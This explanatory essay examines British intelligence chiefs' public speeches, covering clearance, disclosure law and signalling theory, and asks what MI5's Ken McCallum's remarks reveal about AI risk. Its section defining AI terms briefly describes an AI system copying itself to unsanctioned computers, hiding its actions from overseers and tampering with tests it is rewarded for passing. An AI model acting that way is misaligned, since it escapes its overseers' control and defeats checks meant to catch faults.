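# What British intelligence chiefs' public speeches reveal about their services' views of AI risk

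## The three services and how their chiefs came to speak in public

The United Kingdom has three national intelligence services. MI5 works against threats inside the country, MI6 gathers secret intelligence abroad, and GCHQ intercepts foreign communications and protects British ones. For most of the twentieth century their chiefs were anonymous and did not address the public. They now give speeches, which the government publishes. Since October 2025 one of them has discussed a subject new to these speeches, AI systems that people might fail to control.

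Sir Ken McCallum, Director General of MI5, raised AI risk in his yearly speech on threats to the country, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*. After covering terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, he said MI5 also had to think ahead about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (McCallum, 2025). He added that he was not forecasting film plots, but Insurance Journal (2025) reported the remark next to talk of a "Terminator" future.

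It is hard for an outsider to tell how much that sentence reveals about the British services' view of the risk, because MI5 publishes almost none of its assessments and listeners cannot ask to see the work behind a line in a speech. The wording is consistent with months of classified study or with little more than the chief's recent reading. The history of how intelligence chiefs came to speak in public, and the reasons they give for doing so, offer some help in interpreting it.

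### Three services, two ministers

MI5, formally the Security Service, dates from 1909. Its officers investigate terrorists and the agents of foreign states in the UK, but they rely on the police to make arrests. One of its branches, the National Protective Security Authority, advises companies, universities and people in public life on how to protect themselves. MI5 answers to the Home Secretary, who announced Ken McCallum's appointment as Director General in March 2020 (MI5, 2020). McCallum (2021) said in *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* that, as part of routine counter-terrorism work, he and the police brief the Home Secretary every week on the most immediate threats to life.

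MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), recruits people inside foreign governments and armed groups who can report what those bodies want to hide. Its head is called the Chief, or C. In *MI6 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage* (2018), Alex Younger, Chief from 2014 to 2020, told students at St Andrews that human intelligence was the service's fundamental role. He also said that MI6 had to be able to change an adversary's behaviour as well as discover it, meaning that it carries out covert action.

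GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters in Cheltenham, grew out of the codebreaking organisation at Bletchley Park. It collects intelligence from communications and other electronic signals. Since 2016 it has also included the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public and businesses on defending their computer systems. Both MI6 and GCHQ answer to the Foreign Secretary.

MI5 has more control than MI6 over what it works on. Sir John Sawers, C from 2009 to 2014, said that MI6 "does not choose what it does" and that ministers, through the National Security Council, set out what they want to know. The government's *"Britain's secret frontline" MI6 Chief speaks in public for the first time* (2010) also quotes him as saying that "in the end, the Foreign Secretary decides what we do". MI5 works under the Home Secretary's authority, but the Director General controls its operations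 and the service picks its own cases. McCallum said in 2021 that every decision to investigate one lead is in effect a decision to leave another. So when the head of MI5 says that the service is turning its attention to something, the choice is largely the service's own. MI5 does not decide policy, however. On China, for instance, McCallum said in 2025 that the choices were for government, with security advice from services like his.

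### Avowal

Avowal is the government's official acknowledgement that a service, its head or one of its activities exists. It came in stages in Britain, starting with MI5.

MI5 had no basis in statute until 1989. It worked under a short directive that the Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, had issued to its Director General in 1952. Lord Denning's 1963 report on the Profumo affair printed the directive, so MI5's existence was hardly a secret. In the 1980s, court cases on two continents over *Spycatcher*, a former officer's memoir, made the government's efforts at secrecy look foolish. People on whom MI5 had kept files also complained under the European Convention on Human Rights that a service without a legal footing should not be keeping them.

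The Security Service Act 1989 put MI5 on a statutory footing under the authority of the Secretary of State. It required the Director General to report every year to the Prime Minister and the Home Secretary, and forbade the service to further the interests of any political party. The Act defines MI5's function as protecting national security, in particular against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the agents of foreign powers, and attempts to overthrow parliamentary democracy. All of these threats involve human adversaries. But the words "in particular" mean the list is not exhaustive, so a danger with no person behind it can still fall to MI5 if it threatens national security.

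In December 1991 the government announced that Stella Rimington would be the next Director General of MI5, the first whose name it had made public on appointment. It did not publish a photograph. Newspapers looked for one, and for her address, and she had to move house. An official booklet about MI5, published in 1993, included her picture. In June 1994, still in office, she gave the Dimbleby Lecture on BBC television, under the title *Security and Democracy: Is There a Conflict?* She argued that there need be no conflict if a service works within the law and under proper supervision.

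The government acknowledged MI6 a little later, in May 1992, when the Prime Minister, John Major, told the House of Commons that the service existed and that Sir Colin McColl was its chief. Ministers had spoken openly of GCHQ before that, most famously in January 1984, when Geoffrey Howe, the Foreign Secretary, banned trade unions there. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 put both services on a statutory footing, as the 1989 Act had done for MI5.

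The 1994 Act also created the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), a group of nine members from both Houses of Parliament that oversees the three services and sees classified material. At first the Prime Minister chose its members. The Justice and Security Act 2013 made it a committee of Parliament, gave the two Houses the power to appoint members from the Prime Minister's nominees, and extended its remit to past operations. The Prime Minister can still have passages removed from its reports before publication, but the committee can push a chief into a public admission. In his St Andrews speech, Younger called its report on the years after the September 2001 attacks hard reading. He conceded that MI6 had sent some officers into a situation they were not fully prepared for and had been slow to correct this.

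In these years the government avowed the services and their chiefs, but not their operations. The services neither confirm nor deny any particular claim about operations, and their chiefs follow this policy when they speak in public.

### The calendar of speeches

MI5's chiefs began speaking regularly only after the attacks of September 2001, as the threat from Al Qaeda gave the service something urgent to tell the public. Eliza Manningham-Buller, Director General from 2002 to 2007, spoke in The Hague in September 2005 and at Queen Mary, University of London, in November 2006. Jonathan Evans, who succeeded her and served until 2013, addressed the Society of Editors in Manchester in November 2007 and gave his best-known later speech at the Mansion House in June 2012, before the London Olympics.

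The chiefs of the other two services followed in October 2010. On 12 October Iain Lobban gave the first public speech by a serving Director of GCHQ, on cyber security, at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. On 28 October Sawers became the first serving chief of MI6 to make a public speech, addressing the Society of Editors. He had reasons to speak then. According to the government's news story, the first authorised history of MI6 had come out a month earlier and a new National Security Strategy had just been published. He also spent part of the speech answering accusations that the service had been too close to torture.

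Andrew Parker, who led MI5 from 2013 to 2020, continued the practice of speaking in public. *Director General Andrew Parker* (Parker, 2017) describes him as the first holder of the post to give a speech on camera. The BBC had broadcast Rimington's lecture twenty-three years earlier, so MI5's claim probably refers to speeches it arranged itself.

Under McCallum the speeches became a series, which MI5 calls annual threat updates, though the first was presented simply as an address to journalists. The BBC's *New MI5 chief says UK facing 'nasty mix' of threats* (2020) described it as his first media briefing since taking over six months earlier. MI5's *News and Speeches* gives the dates of the fourth and fifth speeches. A Reuters summary carried by Al-Monitor, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), gives the date of the sixth.

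| Date | Setting | Months since the last |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2020 | Address to journalists | – |
| 14 July 2021 | Thames House, MI5's headquarters | 9 |
| 16 November 2022 | Thames House | 16 |
| 8 October 2024 | Counter Terrorism Operations Centre, west London | 23 |
| 16 October 2025 | Thames House | 12 |
| 13 October 2026 | Thames House | 12 |

There was no update in 2023, and MI5 does not seem to have explained why. Thompson (2024), in *MI5 'alive' to risk Middle East tensions pose to terror threat*, could therefore call the October 2024 speech rare. The Thaiger's *MI5 chief warns of Russian chaos and rising terror threats in UK* (2024) called it McCallum's first speech in two years, which is true only of the updates. In October 2023 he appeared in California with the heads of the other domestic services in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the UK with the United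 States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Outside the updates, he has also given the Bowman Lecture at the University of Glasgow and, in the summer of 2022, spoken about China alongside Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI.

MI6 chiefs speak in public less regularly. "This is only my second public speech in 4 years," Younger said in December 2018, warning his audience that they might wait a long time for a third. His successor, Richard Moore, gave his main speeches in London in November 2021, in Prague in July 2023 and in Istanbul in September 2025, days before he left. Blaise Metreweli took over that October and spoke in December. The brief official notice, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of MI6, 15 December 2025* (Metreweli, 2025), gives her theme as keeping the UK safe while "the rules of conflict are being rewritten". GCHQ's directors fall somewhere in between, speaking regularly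 at the government's cyber security conference and giving an occasional lecture elsewhere, as Jeremy Fleming did at Imperial College London in 2021. The practice has also spread beyond the three services. The head of Defence Intelligence, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence, spoke at a Cambridge seminar on 20 November 2026, and the ministry published the transcript, *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar* (Jones, 2026), the next day.

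This leaves the MI5 updates as by far the best material for following a service's thinking. Ken McCallum has given all six, returning to the same subjects roughly once a year, so it is easy to notice when he adds or drops one. But because all six are his, nobody can yet say how much the series reflects MI5 and how much it reflects him. McCallum (2022), in *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update*, described openness as a feature of his own tenure.

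### Why the chiefs say they speak

In *Director General Ken McCallum makes first public address*, McCallum (2020) said that too much noise about terrorism gives "oxygen" to terrorists. But MI5's successes are mostly invisible, and it needs to be visible to find new partners and reach talented people. He thought it healthy for the Director General to offer, from time to time, "the best balanced view we can" of covert threats.

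McCallum gave his fullest list of reasons for speaking publicly the following July. He said that the public deserves to know what shapes MI5's priorities because MI5 serves the public, that threats increasingly touch everybody's lives, and that more people will consider joining if they know who already works there. He also said he was proud of staff who cannot be recognised as individuals and who depend on public trust. By 2022 he was calling this approach "openness with a purpose", while adding that methods, agents and operations would stay secret.

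MI6's chiefs gave some of the same reasons, but more reluctantly. "I am a spy. And less is more," Younger said. He made an exception because he wanted people to know what MI6 does, as opposed to the myths about it, and because he wanted young people from every background to apply. Eight years earlier, Sawers had set out to show that secret work could be lawful and ethical, which was the main question at the time. Evans (2016) gave the most general justification, after he had left office, in *One People Oration 2016*, a lecture at Westminster Abbey. He contrasted security chiefs who try to keep their people safe with those who try to keep their president safe from the people, and put the British services in the first group.

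Nearly all of these accounts mention recruitment, and there is no reason to doubt it, because a service that cannot advertise its work has few other ways to attract mathematicians and linguists. None lists persuasion, although the speeches contain plenty of it. In July 2021, McCallum argued for a new law on state threats while the government was still consulting on it, and made what he called a public plea to technology companies over encrypted messages. No chief claims to be publishing an intelligence assessment either. The closest they come is to offer "the best balanced view we can", which implies a fair summary, but they don't explain how they reached it.

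### The AI terms

Three terms recur whenever the chiefs discuss AI. The first, AI misuse, means harm done by people who use AI as a tool. In 2025 McCallum cited would-be terrorists who try to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and states that use it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyber attacks. Misuse always involves a person to find and stop, so it fits the work the services have always done.

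Loss of control is the possibility that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct it. For example, the system might copy itself to computers its operators do not run, or hide what it is doing from the people meant to check it. McCallum said in the same speech that an AI system may never "mean" harm but could still cause it.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Engineers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data and reward them for good results, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and a system may learn to pursue something slightly different from what the engineers wanted. For example, a system rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. In a weak system this is a product fault, but if the system is capable enough to get round the people supervising it,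 they can lose control of it.

LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes McCallum's October 2026 explanation of misalignment, in which he said that people have no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". This describes the capability that would make misalignment dangerous, but leaves out misalignment itself, the gap between what the makers wanted and what the system pursues. A listener who took his explanation for a definition would think that intelligence alone was the problem.

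In both years he has named the same partner in this work, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test advanced AI models, often before release, to see whether they could help someone mount a cyber attack or make a biological weapon. They also test the safeguards that companies build into their models and study whether a system could escape human control. Companies give it access by agreement, since no British law requires them to.

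AISI is a research body and does not spy. By October 2026, McCallum was describing all three services as working closely with it, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). He also announced a separate body, the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), which draws on secret and open sources. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) places it in MI5's headquarters. AISI publishes much of what it finds, so outsiders can check a chief's remarks on AI against its findings. They can seldom check what a chief says about a terrorist plot.

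## What official clearance of a speech does and does not guarantee

Before MI5 publishes a speech by its chief, somebody clears it, meaning that they approve the text for release. Clearance does not imply that the government has declassified the reports behind the speech, that ministers agree with it, or that the service's analysts have endorsed it as a formal assessment.

### What clearance checks

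The fullest public account of the process concerns the reports of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which also contain secret material. The committee's *Annual Report 2021–2022* (2022) sets out the steps. The services first check the facts. They may then ask the committee to remove passages that would damage their work, for example by revealing targets, methods or sources, but must show what the damage would be. If the committee refuses and a service still expects serious harm, the head of that service has to argue the case in person. The Prime Minister then confirms that nothing left in the text would prejudice the services' work.

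After the fact check, each later stage of the review tests only for harm, so nobody has to agree with the committee. The same annual report went through this process and still accused the services of missing deadlines so persistently that they had "severely hampered" the committee's inquiries.

The process can also miss material that the services want removed. The committee completed a report on extreme right-wing terrorism in July 2021, and the services had finished asking for cuts by early January 2022. They then asked for more cuts that they had missed, after the Prime Minister had reviewed the text on their advice that it was safe.

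The ISC marks redactions in its reports with three asterisks, but speeches carry no such marks. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the few sentences on autonomous AI in McCallum's 2025 update are all the drafters wrote or what remained after cuts.

Clearing a speech releases only its words, whereas declassifying a document lets other people read and judge it. In *MI5 chief says China is a security threat to UK*, Lawless of the Associated Press reported two figures from the 2025 update: a 35 per cent rise in a year in the number of people MI5 was investigating over state threats, and more than 20 "potentially lethal" Iran-backed plots in twelve months. MI5 had cleared both figures but had not released the files behind them, so outsiders could not check what made a plot count as potentially lethal.

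Clearance also does not turn a chief's statement into a formal assessment. Some statements in these speeches do repeat formal assessments, such as the national threat level. Analysts at the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre follow set procedures to decide the level, and each level has a fixed meaning, so "severe" means an attack is highly likely. When McCallum said in 2025 that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, he gave no level or likelihood. He may have had a formal assessment in mind, but his service's clearance of the sentence is not evidence that he did.

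### The law on what a chief may disclose

The *Security Service Act 1989* requires the Director General of MI5 to ensure that the service has arrangements limiting its disclosures to what its functions require, or to what is needed to prevent or detect serious crime or for criminal proceedings. The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* places a similar duty on the Chief of MI6, but also allows disclosure in "the interests of national security". This extra ground probably makes little difference to speeches, since protecting national security is already MI5's main function. The 1994 Act has a comparable provision for the Director of GCHQ.

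A speech therefore needs a purpose connected with the service's work. Sir David Omand, a former Security and Intelligence Co-ordinator at the Cabinet Office, gave two possible purposes in *Reflections on Secret Intelligence* (2005). He said that government had to decide what to tell the public about the threat, both to justify practical security advice and to allow an informed debate about policy. Warning potential targets or persuading somebody to report a suspicion fits easily under the 1989 Act. So does a warning about AI, if the Director General thinks it helps to protect the country.

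The 1989 Act leaves the judgement on a speech with the Director General and does not require a minister to approve the text. It does require the Secretary of State's approval in some other cases, such as the rules under which MI5 may disclose information for use in employment decisions. But the Secretary of State appoints the Director General, and Whitehall practice may well be stricter than the statute.

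The 1989 Act's ban on furthering a political party's interests, which the 1994 Act repeats for MI6, is narrower than a duty to stay out of politics. A chief may speak about issues on which the parties disagree, and may say something that suits one of them, as long as he is not trying to help that party.

The criminal law backs these duties. Under the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, a current or former member of the services commits an offence by disclosing, without lawful authority, any information about security or intelligence obtained through the job. Prosecutors need not show that the disclosure did damage or was likely to, as they must for most other officials. The offence also covers statements that only purport to disclose such information, so an officer who bluffed about secret knowledge could break the law.

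For a Crown servant, lawful authority means that the disclosure is "in accordance with his official duty". A junior officer can point to a superior's permission, but a chief is responsible for his service's arrangements on disclosure, and the Act does not name anyone who must authorise him. His legal position when he gives a speech therefore depends largely on his own judgement of his duty. The statutory test is whether he has authority to disclose the information, not whether the information is correct.

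Former chiefs' public remarks may not have been cleared. In May 2019 a former Director of GCHQ appeared in *The Hunt for Jihadi John*, a Channel 4 documentary, and described how the services had identified Mohammed Emwazi, the Islamic State killer known by that name. According to its *Annual Report 2019–2021* (2021), the Intelligence and Security Committee asked the Cabinet Secretary whether the former Director had sought clearance. The committee was told that the government had "not endorsed" the appearance, and that the serving Director had written to remind his predecessor to seek approval before discussing such matters in the media. The committee was surprised that no further action was taken.

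In 2005 Omand told his audience that his opinions were his own and that they should not take them as official policy, as is more usual for a retired official. A serving chief can hardly say this, at least when speaking at his own headquarters.

### Neither confirm nor deny

Even with legal authority to speak, chiefs follow the policy of neither confirming nor denying claims about secret work (NCND). The policy only works if it covers false claims as well as true ones, because if chiefs denied every false story, people would take silence about the next one as confirmation. NCND is a policy, not a statute, and the services can depart from it. MI5 gave courts false evidence about whether it had departed from the policy in *Beth v the Security Service*, and published a statement by McCallum on the case in March 2026.

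The policy leaves speeches vague about operations. In October 2025 McCallum said that his service had intervened against a threat from Beijing within the past week, but Lawless's report gives no name, place or method. A year later he described an investigation into a 13-year-old radicalised by extreme right-wing ideology. According to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, relaying Reuters, the case had enabled a foreign partner, which he did not name, to stop a deadly attack on its own territory. Both stories may well be true and important, but listeners have to take them on trust.

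NCND also affects which subjects a chief can discuss at length. He can talk most freely about operations that have ended in a trial, where the evidence is already public, and about dangers that outsiders study openly, such as loss of control. AI companies and AISI publish much of the research on loss of control, so a chief can discuss it for several minutes without revealing a source or an operation. How much he says about it is therefore a poor guide to how much secret work his service is doing. He may also have to omit important information. If MI5 had learned from an agent that a foreign laboratory had lost control of a system, its chief would probably have to leave this out of a speech, even though it would be among the most important things he knew about AI.

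### Who writes and approves the speeches

Little is public about how the chiefs' speeches are drafted and approved. The two Acts do not mention drafting. The ISC has written about the chiefs' media work but did not describe how they prepare a text or who approves it. Its correspondence about the Channel 4 interview shows only that the Cabinet Office has procedures for handling possible unauthorised disclosures by former chiefs. None of this establishes who wrote McCallum's speeches, whether Home Office officials saw them in advance, or whether a minister has ever asked for a change. Memoirs by earlier chiefs can at most describe the practice of their own time.

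These gaps matter especially for the AI passages. The published text would look the same whether a speechwriter proposed the subject and McCallum liked it, or analysts wrote the passages and several departments commented. An outsider would learn about two people's views in the first case and a much wider body of opinion in the second.

In its 2022 report, the ISC expressed unease about the amount of publicity. It listed a *Daily Mail* interview with the Director General of MI5 about his career; interviews and podcasts with the Director of GCHQ in *The Times*; the Twitter account of the Chief of MI6; and newspaper interviews with unnamed, more junior staff. It accepted that such work could help with recruitment, but warned that media strategies that "go too far" might trivialise the services' work and distract from national security. It also noted that hostile states operate on social media.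 The committee did not accuse any chief of exaggerating a threat.

In Engelsberg Ideas' *The spies make their case*, the intelligence historian Dan Lomas mentions critics who see the chiefs' media work as a kind of lobbying to shape policy. He disagrees, arguing that intelligence chiefs have every reason to speak, provided they do so rarely enough for people to notice. After the 2024 update, the Morning Star's *Spook season with McCallum* objected that people treat such speeches as neutral when they would regard the same words from a politician as partisan. This objection has some force whether or not the content is accurate, since clearance makes a speech look official without showing that anyone has tested its argument.

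### The script and the answers

McCallum takes questions after his annual update. MI5 publishes the speech, and the public learns of his answers mainly through the journalists who were there. His staff no doubt prepare him for likely questions, but he words the answers himself, so only the script can have been cleared word by word.

News reports often blur this distinction. Al-Monitor carried a Reuters summary of the October 2026 update that lists points from the speech together with points from "subsequent questions from media". Readers have to check MI5's version to see which points came from the prepared text.

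MI5 chooses the subjects of its chief's scripted speech, so a subject that appears there is one that the service, or at least its chief, wanted to raise. Journalists choose the subjects of the answers he gives them, so an answer about Brexit or a collapsed trial shows little about MI5's priorities. An answer may still show more of what the chief himself thinks, since he has less time to soften it. Some remarks leave no official text. Lomas describes how Sir Colin McColl, as Chief of MI6 in the early 1990s, entertained journalists in his office and briefed them off the record.

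The two best-known remarks from the last two updates were about a political argument under way at the time, and both raise the question of how far a chief can depart from ministers' positions.

### China, October 2025

In 2024 prosecutors charged Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, an academic, with passing information to China. They used the Official Secrets Act of 1911, which covered spying for an enemy. Both men denied wrongdoing. Prosecutors dropped the case in September 2025. The Director of Public Prosecutions, Stephen Parkinson, said that government officials had been unwilling to testify that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences, between 2021 and 2023. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, denied interfering.

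McCallum gave his update on 16 October, in the middle of this row. Lawless reports that McCallum told reporters that Chinese state actors "of course" presented a threat to national security "every day". He also said he was frustrated when opportunities to prosecute such activity came to nothing, but that decisions about prosecution were not MI5's to make.

McCallum's remarks may not have been a rebuke to the government, though they sound like one given the charge that officials would not call China a threat. By the time he spoke, the government's published position was already that China threatened the UK. Late the previous evening, it had released its witness statements from the case, in which Matthew Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser, called China the biggest state-based threat to the country's economic security and wrote that its espionage harmed British interests.

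He also did not address the disputed point. Prosecutors had wanted evidence about China's status under a particular statute between 2021 and 2023. His phrase "every day" described the present activity of Chinese state actors, which no minister was denying. He stayed close to official language on the wider relationship, calling it a complex mix of risk and opportunity.

The remark shows that the chief could be blunter than ministers on a subject that embarrassed them, and could express frustration at an outcome for which critics blamed the government. It does not show that he would contradict ministers. He may have chosen the words on his own or after a conversation with the Home Office.

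### The Brexit referendum, October 2026

A year later, on 11 October 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the podcast *The Rest Is Politics* that on arriving in Downing Street he had asked whether Russia interfered in the 2016 referendum and had received "the clear answer that yes, there was" interference. In *On Russia, Brexit and an inability to talk to the public*, Arthur Snell, a former diplomat, quotes the reply from Boris Johnson, who became Foreign Secretary just after the vote. Johnson said he had asked the same question and learned of no evidence of "any successful interference", so either the services had changed their view or Burnham was lying. Snell points out that the two statements are compatible, because Burnham had not claimed that the interference succeeded. The public cannot check either account because what officials told each man remains secret.

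Ministers quickly narrowed the claim. On Monday morning Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, said that Russia had tried to interfere and failed (Self, 2026, *Russian attempts to interfere in Brexit vote failed, Foreign Office minister says*). Burnham told the Commons the same day that Russia had attempted to interfere in the 2019 general election, and that it was "inconceivable" this was the first time. On Tuesday his spokesman said that the government did not think the 2016 effort had succeeded, according to Enikos' *Βρετανία*, which draws on the *Guardian*'s coverage.

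McCallum gave his update that Tuesday. Black (2026), in *MI5 chief confirms Russian interference in Brexit referendum*, quotes his answer from the *Independent*: "There is a really important difference between interference attempted and outcome swayed." He cited the public record, "before you even get to any secret intelligence", and named the Russian state outlets Russia Today and Sputnik. He spoke of the "comparative unimpressiveness" of the Russian efforts and said a few more days of argument would delight the Kremlin's online trolls. Antena 3's *Șeful MI5 confirmă că Moscova s-a amestecat în referendumul pentru Brexit*, drawing on the *Guardian*, adds that he agreed with the Prime Minister and offered no new evidence.

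This was a careful answer under NCND. By relying on published reports, he could confirm the attempt without saying whether MI5 held anything secret about it. But the answer was unscripted, and it seems to contain a small mistake. He referred to reports that two parliamentary committees had published in 2019. The one on disinformation did appear that February. The ISC sent its Russia report to the Prime Minister in October 2019 and he cleared it for publication that December, but it did not appear until July 2020. Someone checking a script would probably have caught the date.

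The more important weakness concerns the effect of the interference. The ISC had judged that any impact on the result would be difficult, if not impossible, to assess, and complained that the government had given it no assessment made after the referendum. According to Enikos, outside estimates of the number of Russian-linked accounts that posted about the vote ranged from 54 to 150,000. So "no proof that it changed the result" was a fair summary of the record, but Doughty's "failed" claimed more than anyone had shown. McCallum avoided that mistake when he distinguished the attempt from its outcome, but his word "unimpressiveness" was closer to the minister's version, and Snell asks how anyone would know.

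The episode does not clearly show whether McCallum was speaking independently. He could have been correcting a Prime Minister who had overstated his case, or he could equally have been lending his authority to a line that Downing Street had already adopted. Snell calls him perhaps the most credible messenger of the view that Russia tried and did not succeed, which gives ministers reason to welcome his help and McCallum reason to be careful about giving it. The duty not to further a party's interests does not settle the question either, since an answer that confirmed the attempt and played down its effect gave something to both sides.

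In both 2025 and 2026, the government had made a similar statement public within about a day before the chief spoke. A scripted passage that contradicted what ministers were saying at the time would be a clear sign of independence, but neither remark comes close to that. This proves little about what a chief thinks, because the 1989 Act allows the Director General to report to the Prime Minister or the Home Secretary at any time on any matter relating to MI5's work, and a chief who disagreed with them would normally use that private route first.

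## Whom the speeches address and when a signal is informative

Intelligence chiefs can brief the Prime Minister in private, so they make speeches to reach people they cannot brief, most of whom are not in the room. GB News' *Britain needs to 'defend itself robustly' against Chinese security threats* describes McCallum's audience in October 2025 as security correspondents. Through them he was speaking to Parliament, allied governments, companies, possible recruits, the public and the people his officers were investigating.

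How much any of these listeners should believe him depends on whether he would have said the same thing if the facts had been different. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly using the examples of job applicants and governments in a crisis.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is about employers who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. A unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. The able worker enrols because he gains 1 at a cost of 0.75, while the less able worker does not because the same education would cost him 1.5. The diploma is therefore informative, and employers can use it to sort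 applicants even if the courses taught nothing, because it would cost a less able worker more than he would gain from it.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) applied this idea to governments and distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat believable. One is to tie his hands, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish him for breaking, so that he is penalised only if he backs down. The other is to sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which he pays for whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely, and they should not bluff with either method.

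A chief ties his hands when he says something that events could show to be wrong. McCallum's claim in 2025 that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020 does this, because other officials know the true number. A chief sinks costs when he moves staff to a new subject, as MI5 did in setting up AITAC. McCallum's remark that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but could still cause it does neither, because no event in the next few years could prove it wrong.

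Most of what chiefs say is like this last remark. Economists call it cheap talk, and it can still be informative. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) explains when. In a simple version of their model, an official knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 100. The listener thinks every value equally likely and wants to respond in proportion to the danger. The official wants a slightly stronger response, as if the danger were 10 points higher.

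The listener cannot trust an exact figure, because the official would always be tempted to inflate it. The official can credibly convey at most whether the danger is below or above 30. If he says "low", the listener responds as if it were 15, the middle of that range, and if he says "high", as if it were 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the official wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he has no reason to lie on either side of the line. If he wanted the response to exceed the danger by 25 points or more, nothing he said would be informative. As that gap shrank below 10 points, he could eventually convey finer grades.

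Cheap talk is informative when speaker and listener want nearly the same response, and it becomes vaguer as their wishes diverge. In the example, "low" covers 30 points and "high" covers 70, so when a speaker leans towards alarm, his reassurances narrow the possibilities more than his warnings do.

In the model, the speaker knows something that the listener does not. McCallum clearly has such knowledge about Iranian plots, but he may know little about AI systems that escape human control beyond what AISI and the companies have published. If so, listeners would learn little about the danger even from an honest sentence, though they would still learn that the subject interests MI5's chief.

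### What each audience can learn

The clearest audience for the 2025 speech is the people Russia pays to carry out surveillance and sabotage, whom McCallum addressed directly. "If you are a proxy, you're disposable," he said. He warned that they might not be paid, that their paymasters would abandon them when the police came, and that no prisoner exchange would include them. He would have wanted them to refuse the work however good or bad MI5 was at catching them, so the warning alone is weak evidence that MI5 is good at it. But he could cite court cases that anyone can look up. Six Bulgarians were serving a combined fifty years for working for Russia, and five men had been convicted of burning a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Someone tempted by an online offer also wants to stay out of prison, so their interests and MI5's overlap on this point.

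McCallum also warned the officers giving the orders that they are wrong to think they are "anonymous and unfindable behind their screens". They have no reason to believe him, because he would say the same if MI5 had identified none of them. Governments send Moscow a more informative signal when they expel its officials, because Russia usually expels some of theirs in return. According to Al-Monitor, McCallum said in 2026 that expelling 1,000 Russian officials since the invasion of Ukraine had left Russia dependent on volunteers and criminals.

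Allied governments need the speeches least, since they receive British intelligence privately, but they do get public support from them. McCallum said in his 2025 speech that a plaque from his counterparts in Kyiv hung on his office wall, and that on China "our 5Eyes allies share the same pragmatic approach". The remark about China was also useful at home, in a week when the government was under attack over the collapsed China prosecution. Allies have enough in common with MI5 to believe most of what its chief says, but they probably had this information already.

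Parliament is one audience, and a chief wants to keep its trust because MI5's powers and money depend on it. Near the end of the 2025 speech, after a year in which courts had criticised MI5, McCallum affirmed "on record" the importance it attached to accountability and oversight. A chief who resented oversight would have said the same. His factual claims are more useful to Parliament, because the ISC sees secret material and can ask him about any figure he gives. Other members can do neither, so they have to rely on the committee to notice a mistake.

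McCallum wanted companies to spend more on protecting themselves. He named the official bodies that would advise them and ended, "Check out the NPSA and NCSC websites. Before the morning after." Neither he nor the companies want a successful attack, but the companies pay for the locks and the training. So he probably wants somewhat more protection than they would choose, the kind of gap that Crawford and Sobel describe.

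A chief's relations with technology companies depend on the subject. Lomas's *‘More Open to Stay Secret’* (RUSI, 2021) reported that Richard Moore, then Chief of MI6, appealed to private firms for help with new technology, saying that unlike Q in the Bond films "we cannot do it all in-house". Moore had good reason to be frank with possible suppliers. On encryption, MI5 and the companies have openly disagreed. On loss of control, the companies know more about their own systems than McCallum does, so he can tell them little beyond the fact that the services are taking an interest.

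In 2026, according to LBC, he said he wanted "to talk directly to the British public." He asked people to think of "a flicker in the power grid supplying your home" and of what online algorithms were showing their teenagers. He wanted them to be harder to divide and better prepared for disruption, which most of them would want too. People are also inclined to listen. Lomas's 2021 article cites a YouGov poll in which 58 per cent of respondents had a great deal or some trust in the intelligence services, while 23 per cent had little or none. Hansard Society research in 2019 found that only 33 per cent had confidence in the government.

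MI5 also has a reason not to exaggerate terrorism to the public, since too much publicity helps terrorists. Autonomous AI gains nothing from publicity, so the only remaining restraint on exaggerating it is the risk of looking foolish. McCallum seemed aware of that risk in 2025, when he mentioned "hype and scare-mongering" before discussing the subject.

The speeches tell possible recruits a lot about the people who work for MI5. McCallum closed the 2025 speech by praising staff who "give their all" and go "mostly unthanked". Lomas notes that a few years earlier McCallum had given *The Sun* an interview asking its readers to consider a career in the service. Such talk is fairly credible, because both sides lose if a recruit joins under a false impression and leaves, but it concerns the job and not the threats. McCallum's description of AI software that searches through images to "instantly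 spot the one with a gun in it" would suit this audience well, since an engineer might like to work on it.

### One text for many listeners

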